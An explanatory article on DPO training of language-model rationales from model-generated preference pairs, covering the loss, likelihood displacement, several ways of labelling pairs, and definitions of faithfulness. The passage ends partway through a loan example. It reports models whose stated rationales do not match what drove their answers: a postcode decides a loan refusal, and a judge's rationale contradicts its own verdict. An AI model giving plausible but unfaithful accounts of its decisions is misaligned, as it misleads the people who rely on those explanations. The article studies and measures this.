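# Training language models to give better rationales with model-generated preference pairs: what the labels reward and how they are checked

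## Preference pairs, direct preference optimisation and rationales

A rationale is a text in which a language model gives reasons for its answer. The model may write it before the answer, as a chain of thought, or afterwards, as an explanation. Developers can train a model to write better rationales using preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The labeller is the person or system that decides which response gets which mark. Early work on this kind of training used human labellers, but today the labellers are often language models, sometimes including the model being trained.

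Here is an invented pair. The prompt asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey lasts 95 minutes. A model writes two responses:

- Rationale A: "95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes after that is 16:15. The train arrives at 16:15."
- Rationale B: "The journey takes about an hour and a half, so the train arrives at 16:15."

The labeller marks A as chosen and B as rejected. Both answers are right, so the choice can only concern the rationales. A good reason to prefer A is that B's rationale does not quite support its answer, since an hour and a half after 14:40 is 16:10. But A is also longer, contains more numbers and sounds more careful. A labeller that favoured any of those features would have marked the pair the same way, and the training data do not record the reason for the choice.

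In a preference between rationales, the labeller compares the rationales themselves. These rationales are easy to confuse with written reasons attached to a preference. For example, a labeller might add a note to the pair above, such as "A is better because its arithmetic adds up", which explains the label rather than when the train arrives. The two often occur together, since labelling models now commonly write out some reasoning before they pick a winner, as Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some developers also train on the notes, which is a different technique.

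### From preferences to probabilities

To learn from marks like these, a training method needs some link between "A beat B" and a quantity that a computer can adjust. DPO takes its link from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. The model supposes that each response has a hidden score r, which stands for how good it is, and that the probability of A beating B is

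P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 0.3 gives 0.574 and a lead of 2 gives 0.881. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each rationale a single score, which is a strong assumption. One rationale may be clearer while another better reflects what produced the answer, and the score combines both qualities using whatever weights the labels imply. If a language model did the labelling, the scores that best fit the data describe that language model's choices, regardless of what the designers intended.

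Before DPO, developers used the Bradley-Terry model in a two-stage method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first trained a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to give the chosen responses higher scores than the rejected ones. Then they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This works but is cumbersome. The standard version has to hold four models in memory at once, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), and the language model must keep writing new responses throughout training.

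### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found that some algebra makes the separate reward model unnecessary. The second stage of RLHF maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from just before preference training. This problem has an exact solution:

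π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to response y after prompt x, and π* is the best possible new model. It takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards high scores. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the score:

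r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. Write h for the log-ratio of a response, log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), where π is now the model in training. The loss for one pair is then

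loss = −log σ( β · (h_chosen − h_rejected) )

and training consists of adjusting the model to make the average of this over all pairs as small as possible.

Each h measures how much training has changed a response's probability relative to the reference model. It is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. Dividing by the reference probability matters for rationales because comparing raw probabilities would mostly compare lengths. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are the words or word-pieces that the model handles one at a time), so a long rationale nearly always has a far lower probability than a short one. With the division, both responses in every pair start at zero.

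Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for rationale A and −1 for rationale B, with β at 0.1. These are natural logarithms, so A is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and B has fallen to about 37% of its former probability. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by β gives a margin of 0.3. The logistic function converts this to a modelled preference for A of 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, or 0.554. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero, the modelled preference was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693, so these large changes in probability have raised the modelled preference by only about 7 percentage points.

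The response is this slow because β is small. With β at 0.5, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 1.5, a modelled preference of 0.818 and a loss of 0.201, leaving little loss to remove. The smaller β is, the further the model has to move from the reference before it satisfies the labels and the loss levels off. Developers choose β by trial. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained on pairs of chain-of-thought rationales. For school mathematics problems, they tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and chose 0.1.

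Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight in the gradient, σ( β · (h_rejected − h_chosen) ), sets the size of the step. In the example the weight is σ(−0.3), or 0.426. If the log-ratios were swapped, so that the model ranked the pair wrongly, it would be 0.574. Once the margin reaches 5, the weight is below 0.01 and the pair has little effect on the model. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

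The formula does not include the strength of a preference or the reason for it. If a judge (a language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses) gave the two rationales 9 and 3, the pair enters the loss in the same form as a pair scored 7 and 6.5. The preference label applies to the whole text, and the update spreads over all its tokens, so the model can learn any feature that separates chosen from rejected rationales across the data.

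### Likelihood displacement

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. All figures below use a β of 0.1.

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 |
| −10 | −13 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 |

In the last row, the chosen rationale is about 22,000 times less likely than before training, but the loss is the same as in the row above. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making the model less likely to write the text the labeller preferred. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and it happens often. According to *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

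DPO can make the chosen response less likely, even though its gradient contains a term that raises that response's probability, because both responses depend on the same parameters. If g_c and g_r are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, DPO moves the parameters along g_c − g_r. For a small step, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to |g_c|² − g_c·g_r, and the rejected one in proportion to g_c·g_r − |g_r|². If the two gradients are orthogonal, g_c·g_r is zero, so the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. If they point the same way, with lengths 1 and 1.5, the chosen log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected one by 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75, in units of the step size. Both responses become less likely, although the gap between their log-probabilities grows by 0.25.

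So similarity between the two responses makes the problem more likely, and Razin and colleagues worked out which kind of similarity matters. They derived a score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), from the vectors that the model computes internally as it processes each response. Like the expression above, the score is the overlap between the two responses' summed vectors minus the squared length of the chosen response's summed vector. They then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different levels of the score. In every case, the chosen responses lost more probability when the score was higher. The number of characters or words that differed between the two responses did not predict the effect.

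Whether this matters depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability goes to other responses that are just as good. In their simplest catastrophic case, with answers one token long, training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest and raised the probability of "Yes". The update moves along the difference between the two answers, which has little to do with the negation they share. The same thing happened in a realistic setting, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests using pairs of its own responses. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals.

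Two rationales from the same model for the same answer seem to be a similar case to two refusals. Suppose that rationale A above were paired with a third version that differed only in saying "14:40 plus one hour is 15:40". Both texts would share nearly everything worth learning, namely the conversion of 95 minutes and the two additions. The upward push on these steps from the chosen rationale would almost cancel the downward push from the rejected one, leaving a push along the difference in wording. Razin and colleagues experimented on refusals, one-word answers and general chat data, so applying their findings to same-answer rationales is an inference, though I think most readers of their algebra would make it. They also noticed that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, so a labeller that favours brief rationales may produce more displacement than one that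 favours long ones.

Direct evidence on rationales comes from the experiment by Pang, Yuan and colleagues. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less likely during training, and accuracy on test problems rose from 55.6% to 61.8%. Adding a loss term that rewards a high probability for the chosen solution stopped the fall, and accuracy reached 73.1%. Training only on the chosen solutions gave 65.2% accuracy and made the rejected solutions more likely too. Displacement occurred even though the solutions in each pair had different answers, and one would expect them to overlap less than two rationales for the same answer.

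Extra terms of this kind remain a common remedy. Razin and colleagues got better results by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, but this throws away most of the data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, prefer to keep the difficult pairs and train on them differently. In two popular datasets, they found that the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected responses differed by less than one point in about half the pairs. DPO on these small-gap pairs gave worse models than DPO on large-gap pairs, but the small-gap pairs did help when the model learned only to imitate the chosen response. A small gap in scores does not necessarily mean that the texts are similar, since a judge can rate two very different rationales equally.

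*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, lowering the probability of the whole response. It reduces displacement with a term that acts on low-likelihood tokens. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop the usual loss for pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities under the model. Instead, they make small random changes to the parameters, check whether each change made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update.

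Lambert writes that the exact impact of displacement is not well known. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many general-purpose models, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. Still, a falling loss does not show that the model now writes rationales like the chosen ones. Checking this requires looking at the chosen log-probabilities or at fresh samples.

### How the labels moved from people to models

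The mathematics above does not depend on who does the labelling. Rafailov and colleagues described DPO for human preferences, and earlier RLHF systems typically used tens of thousands of human labels. Before DPO, however, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had already trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm, in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote a short list of principles in plain English, showed a language model two responses to a harmful prompt, and asked it which was better according to one of the principles. They used its answers as the preference labels. Labels for helpfulness still came from people, as did the final evaluation, in which crowdworkers compared the finished assistants and rated the new one less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

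Others soon extended the idea to whole datasets, under the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the method as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that an AI does, which raises the questions of how well the second matches the first and where the mismatch ends up. DPO then removed the reward model, so a judge's verdicts could be used directly in the loss. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for this kind of training are now synthetic, meaning that no person provided the preference labels. The first prominent one was UltraFeedback, in which a strong language model scored the outputs of others. Later examples include the data for the open models Tülu 3, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3. In the last two, the label depends only on which of two models wrote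 the response.

The most obvious reason for the change is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the price of one label for a pair of summaries at $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a commercial annotation service. Lambert's figures show that by 2026 a human label cost $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a label from a frontier model cost less than a cent. Model labels are also faster to replace. When designers change their minds about what to reward, someone has to collect new human labels, whereas Bai and colleagues only had to edit the principles and run the labelling again.

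Qualified labellers are also harder to find for rationales. Almost anyone can say which of two summaries reads better, but judging which of two explanations of a diagnosis or a proof is sound requires following the argument, and few people can do that for a given subject. The 2023 estimate expressly left out the cost of experts, so it probably understates the saving from using a model to label technical rationales. It also doesn't establish whether the model can follow the argument. Lambert notes that later studies got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

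Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. The difference matters because DPO averages over many pairs. Suppose annotators label 20% of pairs the wrong way round, at random. The wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, but the average update still points towards better rationales, at roughly 60% of its full strength, and more data will make up for the loss. A judge that always picks the longer rationale may also agree with careful people on 80% of pairs, if the better rationale is usually the longer one. But its errors all fall on pairs in which the shorter rationale is better, so more labels from the same judge would reinforce the model's preference for length.

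## How a language model produces the pairs

To make preference pairs without human labellers, a developer has to choose where the two candidate rationales come from and how to decide which one is preferred. These choices are separate, though people often use terms like "self-generated" and "synthetic" without distinguishing them. For example, a developer can have a model write all the candidates and use an answer key to select the preferred ones, or have a judge model rank rationales that people wrote.

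Candidates most often come from the model in training, which writes several responses to the same prompt with some randomness. These samples contain the model's own mistakes, so the labels can discourage those mistakes. If every sample has the same flaw, though, no choice among them will discourage it. Some developers therefore add rationales from a second model, rewritten drafts or human text. But when the chosen and rejected texts have different authors, DPO can reduce its loss just by learning one author's style.

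There are four main ways to decide which rationale in a pair is preferred. A judge can score the candidates, or they can be sorted by a checkable outcome, such as a right answer. The designer can also build the pair in a way that determines the label, or a program can compute a score from the model's own behaviour.

### A judge scores several samples

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, give a complete recipe of this kind. LLM-jp-4 is a family of open Japanese models that write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The developers first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, and then DPO. They made the DPO pairs in five steps:

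1. Draw a prompt, usually at random from the fine-tuning data.
2. Sample four responses from the fine-tuned model.
3. Have a judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, give each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The criteria are usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. For one set of safety prompts, the judge scores safety from 1 to 5 instead.
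4. Mark the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If several share the lowest score, up to two of them can serve as rejected responses.
5. Discard pairs that fail any of three filters.

The score filter keeps a helpfulness pair only if the winner scored above 6. DPO compares the two responses only with each other, so without this minimum, it could train the model towards a response that scored 4 just because the other scored 1. The gap filter requires a difference of at least 2 points. Scores are whole numbers, so a one-point gap may just be noise in the judge's scoring, and Pang, Zhu and colleagues found that DPO on small-gap pairs gave worse models. The safety scale is shorter, so the winner must score above 3 and the gap must be at least 1 point.

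The third filter drops pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit bias from differences in the length of the final answer. Some bias can remain, because if every chosen response had 290 tokens and every rejected one had 200, all the pairs would pass and the model could still learn that longer is better.

The score and gap filters also select for prompts on which the model is inconsistent, because a prompt it always handles well produces no gap and one it always handles badly produces no winner above 6. This may explain why, in the final data for the smaller model, one collection of mathematics prompts supplied 5,000 pairs at each of the low and medium reasoning-effort settings but only 874 at the high setting. With more reasoning, all four samples are probably right more often, although a limit on response length may also have removed some pairs. In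 total, the recipe produced about 154,600 pairs for the smaller model and 144,100 for the larger.

For rationales, the main problem is a mismatch between the judge's instructions and the loss. The judge is instructed to rate mainly the final answer and not to penalise differences in reasoning length that come from the effort setting. The DPO loss, however, sums log-probabilities over the entire response, including the reasoning. If a response has 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, ten of every eleven terms in the sum come from the reasoning, which the judge was told to largely ignore. Training makes the chosen reasoning more likely because the answer after it scored well, so it improves the model's rationales only to the extent that good answers come from good reasoning.

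The same judge, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote most of the reasoning and answers in the earlier fine-tuning data. It rated that data too, and only responses with full marks on five criteria were kept. Any quirk in its preferences could therefore enter the trained model at three points: when it wrote the data, when it rated the data, and when it judged the pairs. Liu and colleagues relied on it so heavily partly for legal reasons. They excluded models whose terms restrict using their outputs to train competitors, which ruled out OpenAI's proprietary models and Anthropic's Claude.

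A judge can also be more specialised. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a model that explains why viewers like or dislike a livestream. Because these rationales explain other people's preferences, the developers could draw on viewers' own written answers to questionnaires. After fine-tuning the model on 187,532 examples distilled from these answers, they sampled several rationales for each of about 7,000 cases and paired the best with the worst, a step they called quality-refining DPO.

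The judge consisted of six evaluators and a reviewer. Each evaluator scored one quality from 1 to 4: coherence, relevance, specificity, safety, grounding in the livestream, or consistency with the requested like or dislike. The reviewer then gave an overall score, which could not exceed 2 if relevance, safety, consistency or grounding had scored 2 or lower. This limit prevents fluent writing from offsetting an invented fact. The developers trained all seven on expert annotations. On test cases, the overall score differed from the experts' by 0.20 points on average. The difference was 0.58 for a small general-purpose model without this training and 0.12 between experts.

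Quality-refining DPO raised the average score for specificity from 3.07 to 3.32 and the overall score from 3.15 to 3.33. But the same judge picked the pairs and gave these scores, so the gains mainly show that the model learned the judge's preferences. The developers also measured how close in meaning the rationales were to viewers' original answers. This is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on the judge, and it stayed at 0.82, though it may be too coarse to detect added detail.

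In both recipes, the judge and the model in training are different systems, but *Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses one model for both roles.

### A checkable outcome decides

Many questions have known answers. For these, the simplest labeller marks a rationale as chosen if it led to the right answer and rejected if it did not, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues did for school mathematics. Comparing an answer with a key takes almost no compute, and the rationale's length and tone do not affect the result.

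A right answer does not show that the reasoning is sound, however. In the train example, rationale B's answer would match the answer key, even though its reasoning leads to 16:10. A model can also guess correctly on a multiple-choice question, make two errors that cancel out, or reach the answer without using the rationale it writes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a model's rationales are sound, and that sound rationales lead to the right answer 95% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time. Sound rationales then produce right answers in 57% of all cases and unsound ones in 16%, so about 22% of the rationales with right answers, which are the ones eligible to be chosen, are unsound. About 11% of the rejected rationales are sound but end in a slip. Training will mostly average out the unsound rationales that reach right answers if they have nothing in common, but if they rely on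 a shortcut that works throughout the dataset, the labels reward that shortcut.

#### Follow-up questions

Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, tried to catch such cases with a method called CREST. For each multiple-choice question, a model writes 16 rationales and an answer based on each. It then gets each rationale again, with one follow-up question per option about whether that option is correct. Each rationale receives two scores. The first, z, is 1 if the original answer was right and 0 otherwise. The second, z̃, is the number of follow-up questions answered correctly. If the train question offered 16:10 as an option, a model working from rationale B might well accept it, and B would then lose a point in z̃ that A would keep.

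Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on rationales that led to the right answer and failed no more than a set number of follow-ups. They then made one set of pairs from differences in z and another from differences in z̃, and mixed them. A weight λ sets the share of follow-up pairs, so with λ at 0.4, 4,000 of 10,000 training pairs would be follow-up pairs. The follow-up pairs let the labels distinguish between two rationales that both reached the right answer.

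The z̃ score still depends heavily on correctness. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a rationale that clearly supports one wrong option will fail two follow-ups, the one about that option and the one about the true answer, and pass the other three. About 60% of the rationales with wrong answers on that dataset scored exactly 3. Lee and colleagues also point out that two rationales can get the same score for different reasons. One may identify the right option and rule out one wrong option, while the other rules out two wrong options but doesn't help with the right one.

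The follow-up pairs did change what the model learned. On ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions, raising λ improved accuracy on the hard questions and reduced it on the easy ones, which contain biases that a model can exploit. Overall accuracy was highest with λ at 0.6. Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate rationales for 100 ReClor questions:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Logical correctness | Logical robustness |
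|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on filtered rationales | 3.28 | 2.92 |
| The same, then DPO on answer-based pairs only | 3.41 | 2.81 |
| The same, then DPO on the mixture (CREST) | 3.51 | 2.95 |

Here correctness refers to the final answer, and robustness refers to whether the steps generalise and avoid contradiction. When answers were the only label, the model answered better but reasoned slightly worse, as expected if some unsound rationales had been accepted. But the drop is only 0.11 points on 100 questions, so the λ results are stronger evidence.

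DPO on the mixture raised ReClor accuracy from 66.1% to 69.5%, but training the same model to answer without rationales reached 77.4%. On the other two datasets, CREST was slightly more accurate than answer-only training. Lee and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, where the follow-ups come from the answer options, and someone would have to write them for open questions.

#### The likelihood of the right answer

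A right-or-wrong check also says nothing about how strongly a rationale supports the answer. Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion*, used a graded score instead. They call the training step selective rationale optimisation. It starts with two variants of one small model, which they fine-tuned on different halves of the same instruction data so that they would write differently. Each variant writes a rationale for a question, and then each revises both drafts. A third version of the model, trained on all the data, supplies the score:

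score(rationale) = π(right answer | question, rationale)

The score is the probability that the model assigns to the known right answer after reading the rationale. The higher-scoring draft becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected one, and the same goes for the revisions. A filter then removes any pair whose chosen response does not make the right answer more likely than it was with no rationale. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.50 without a rationale, and the two drafts change it to 0.45 and 0.30, the filter removes the pair because even the better draft lowers the probability.

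Patnaik and colleagues tested each part of the method by removing or replacing it. With Llama 3 8B, the full method reached 81.1% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy was 75.5% without the filter and 78.2% with a prompted judge in place of the likelihood score. The judge also did worse on the other four datasets, by 1.4 to 4.6 points. It was another copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the result may not hold for judges the size of gpt-oss-120b. The result suggests that a small model's probabilities can indicate how useful a rationale is better than the ratings the model writes when asked.

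A rationale can score well without explaining anything. One that only stated "the train arrives at 16:15", for example, would make the right answer almost certain. An unsound argument can also score well, because the score measures only whether a text leads this model to the right answer.

#### Judges trained on their own judgements

Developers can use the same approach to train judges. When a judge compares two responses and explains its verdict, the verdict is its answer and the explanation is its rationale. If people have labelled the two responses, their label serves as the answer key. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) built a judge called Con-J this way in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*. They sampled eight judgements of each comparison from a 7-billion-parameter model, then paired judgements that matched the human label with ones that did not.

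Often all eight judgements agreed, leaving nothing to pair. Ye and colleagues therefore also gave the model a hint about which response was better, once correct and once incorrect, and asked for a judgement to match. This guarantees a pair for every comparison. Accuracy on mathematics was 63.4% before training, 77.4% after training without hints and 85.0% after training with them. Training only on the correct judgements gave 64.2%. A drawback of the hints is that some of the chosen rationales were written to justify a verdict the model had already been given.

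As training went on, GPT-4o rated the content of Con-J's rationales as more correct, but the rationales agreed less well with the verdicts they were supposed to support. In one problem, soldiers lay 350 metres of a 2,000-metre line per day for three days, and the question is how much they must lay on each of the two remaining days. One response said 700 metres and the other said 475, which is right. Con-J picked the right response, so its judgement would count as correct when checked against an answer key, but its rationale called the wrong response "straightforward and accurate" and also said that the other's result was correct.

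Ye and colleagues suspect that training on the labels improved the verdicts faster than the reasoning because the labels concern only the verdict. They also report that controlling the quality of the rationales during training improved both the rationales and the accuracy of the verdicts.

### The construction of the pair fixes the label

A designer can also avoid judging the responses by deliberately making one better or worse than the other. The simplest way is to damage a good rationale, for instance by changing "one hour after 14:40 is 15:40" to "one hour after 14:40 is 15:50". The original becomes the chosen response and the damaged copy the rejected one. This gives the designer precise control over how the two texts differ, but the model learns to avoid only the kinds of error the designer thought to insert. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data also fit this approach, because their labels depend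 on which model wrote the response.

#### Refined rationales

Another way to make pairs is to improve a rationale and reject the drafts. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, observe that reasoning can be redundant, contradictory or illogical even when its answer is right. They assume that every sound solution to a problem passes through the same few essential points, which they call decision pivots. Their method samples several rationales, keeps those that reached the right answer, and uses a specially fine-tuned copy of the model to merge them into one short rationale. If the short version still leads to the right answer, it becomes the chosen response and each longer original becomes a rejected one.

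Both rationales in every pair therefore have the right answer, so the label cannot simply reward correctness. Cho and colleagues report higher accuracy on logic, medicine and mathematics questions after training on these pairs. They argue that DPO raises probabilities where the two rationales differ, and that these places are the pivots. But they define pivots as shared by all correct rationales, so the chosen and rejected rationales should both contain them. The two differ mostly in the material that the merging removed, and in wording and length. The gain in accuracy may well be real, but it could come from learning to leave out digressions, and these pairs cannot separate that from learning which steps matter.

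#### Human references

Another option is to use a human rationale as the chosen response. Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* for a question with no single right answer. They asked 27 people to read transcripts from Los Angeles police cameras, rate how respectful the officer and the driver were from 1 to 5, and explain each rating. Five of the annotators had worked in law enforcement, two had a history of arrest or imprisonment, and the other 20 had neither background. The model had to predict what a given annotator would say.

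The researchers built two sets of pairs. In the first, the chosen response was one annotator's rating and rationale for a stop, and the rejected responses were other annotators' ratings and rationales for the same stop. Nobody had to judge quality, because "better" meant closer to that annotator's view. The same rationale can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another, depending on whose view the model is prompted to give.

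The second set used a rubric, a checklist of respectful and disrespectful behaviour under headings such as emotions, professionalism and communication. A judge, LLaMA-3-70B, marked which items each rationale mentioned. The researchers compared each machine-written candidate with the human rationale using the F1 score, which is high only if the candidate mentions most of the same items and few others. The chosen pool contained the human rationale, close paraphrases of it and candidates that scored above one threshold. Candidates that scored below another threshold went into the rejected pool, and the researchers discarded most of those in between. They also rejected candidates with particular faults, such as claiming warmth that the annotator had not mentioned.

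This design still uses a judge, but for the much narrower task of deciding whether a rationale mentions a greeting or an insult. The human text determines which answers count as good. The paraphrases and close matches also put machine-written text on both sides of the pairs, which makes style a less reliable cue. If every chosen rationale were human and every rejected one machine-written, the model could satisfy the labels by imitating human style.

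After fine-tuning, DPO on the rubric pairs raised the average F1 score from 65.3% to 67.4% for rationales about officers and from 68.1% to 69.9% for those about drivers. These gains are small, and the same kind of score was used to sort the pairs. For annotators with neither a police background nor an arrest record, the score for officer rationales rose from 64.0% to 66.4%, but the model's average error in predicting the ratings that those rationales explain grew from 0.57 to 0.637 points.

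### A score computed from the model decides

A developer can also compare a rationale with how the model arrived at its answer, whereas the labellers described so far use something outside the model, namely a judge's opinion, an answer key or a reference text. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, then gives "tedious" as the deciding word in one rationale and "overlong" in another. A program deletes each word in turn and reruns the model. If the answer changes only when "tedious" is missing, the first rationale becomes the chosen response.

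This is a counterfactual test. Another version uses attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The preferred rationale is the one whose stated reasons match those estimates. Neither version requires an answer key or a judgment about the writing. The label would be the same even if the review were positive and the model had misread it, because the aim is an accurate account of what the model did.

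Patnaik and colleagues' score also comes from a model's probabilities, but it measures support for the right answer, whereas the kind of score described here concerns the answer the model gave, right or wrong.

### Costs and typical errors

| Labeller | Main cost | What the label depends on | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | A call to a capable model for each candidate | The text and the judge's knowledge of the subject | Prefers features that resemble quality, such as length or confidence |
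| Checkable outcome | An answer key, then cheap checks | The answer, or how far the rationale leads to it | Accepts unsound reasoning with a right answer |
| Construction | Making or collecting one side of each pair | How the two texts came about | Teaches side effects of the construction, such as style or brevity |
| Score computed from the model | Repeated runs, sometimes access to the model's internals | The link between the rationale and the model's own answer | Repeats any error in the measure, and can favour a true account of bad reasoning |

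The amount of work varies a great deal within each row. The LLM-jp-4 recipe needs four judge calls per prompt. CREST needs no judge, but with 16 rationales and five options, the model must answer 96 short questions for every original one. Patnaik and colleagues run a small model once for each of six rationales and once without a rationale. The answer key can take the most work if it does not already exist. For Con-J's mathematics data, one person labelled each of about 50,000 comparisons and another checked it. Annotation for the police study took 18 months.

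More pairs from the same labeller won't remove the errors in the last column, but combining labellers with different weaknesses may help. Suppose a judge and an answer check each mislabel 20% of pairs, independently of each other. They will agree on 68% of the pairs, and about 6% of those will be mislabelled. Keeping only the pairs they agree on discards about a third of the data, and the calculation fails if both make the same mistakes. They could easily both mislabel a pair containing a fluent rationale that reaches the right answer by a bad argument, since the answer check will pass it and the judge may rate it highly for its fluency.

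## What makes a rationale good, and which labellers can tell

A judge, an answer key and a counterfactual test can each pick out a different rationale from the same set, and all three may be working properly. "Better" covers several qualities, and a rationale can have one of them and lack the others. Five matter here:

- Factual correctness is the degree to which a rationale's claims about the input and the world are true.
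- Logical support is the degree to which those claims, if they were true, would justify the answer.
- Plausibility is how convincing and coherent the rationale seems to a reader.
- Faithfulness is how well the rationale reflects what actually determined the model's answer.
- Usefulness is how much better a particular reader does a particular task with the rationale than without it.

Factual correctness and logical support are easy to confuse. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, separate them using the claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The claim is false, because he died in 1955, and it is also a logical error if the rationale has just said that he was born in 1879 and lived to 76. If the rationale had instead said he was born in 1889 and lived to 76, the claim would still be false but would follow logically. A step also lacks logical support if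 it relies on something unexplained, such as "Next, we add 42 to 16" when nothing earlier explains the 42. Such failures often precede right answers. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 2024 benchmark in which the share of right answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, whether or not it is faithful or the model was correct. Plausibility depends on the reader, so a rationale that convinces a customer may not convince an accountant. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.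 In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

The literature does not use these words consistently. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges, calls a chain of thought faithful if it actually supports its answer, which is logical support under the definitions above. So a dataset's "faithfulness" labels may have nothing to do with what caused the answers. Lee and Hockenmaier use "utility" to mean that a step helps to reach the right answer, which is roughly what Patnaik and colleagues' likelihood score rewards. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses it to mean helping a person achieve a goal.

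### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications. The prompt contains three rules: debt payments must not exceed 40% of income, the applicant must not have missed more than one payment in the past year, and they must have held their current job for at least three months. One applicant earns £3,000 a month, pays £1,350 of it towards debts, has missed no payments and started a new job four months ago. The model refuses the loan.

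The bank then reruns the model, changing one detail at a time. With debt payments of £900, or 30% of income, the model still refuses. With the original debts and a different postcode, it approves. No other change makes a difference. The postcode therefore determined the refusal, even though the debts would have justified it. Here are four candidate rationales:

- Debts: "Debt payments of £1,350 take up 45% of the applicant's income. The limit is 40%, so the application fails."
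- Postcode: "The application fails because of the applicant's postcode."
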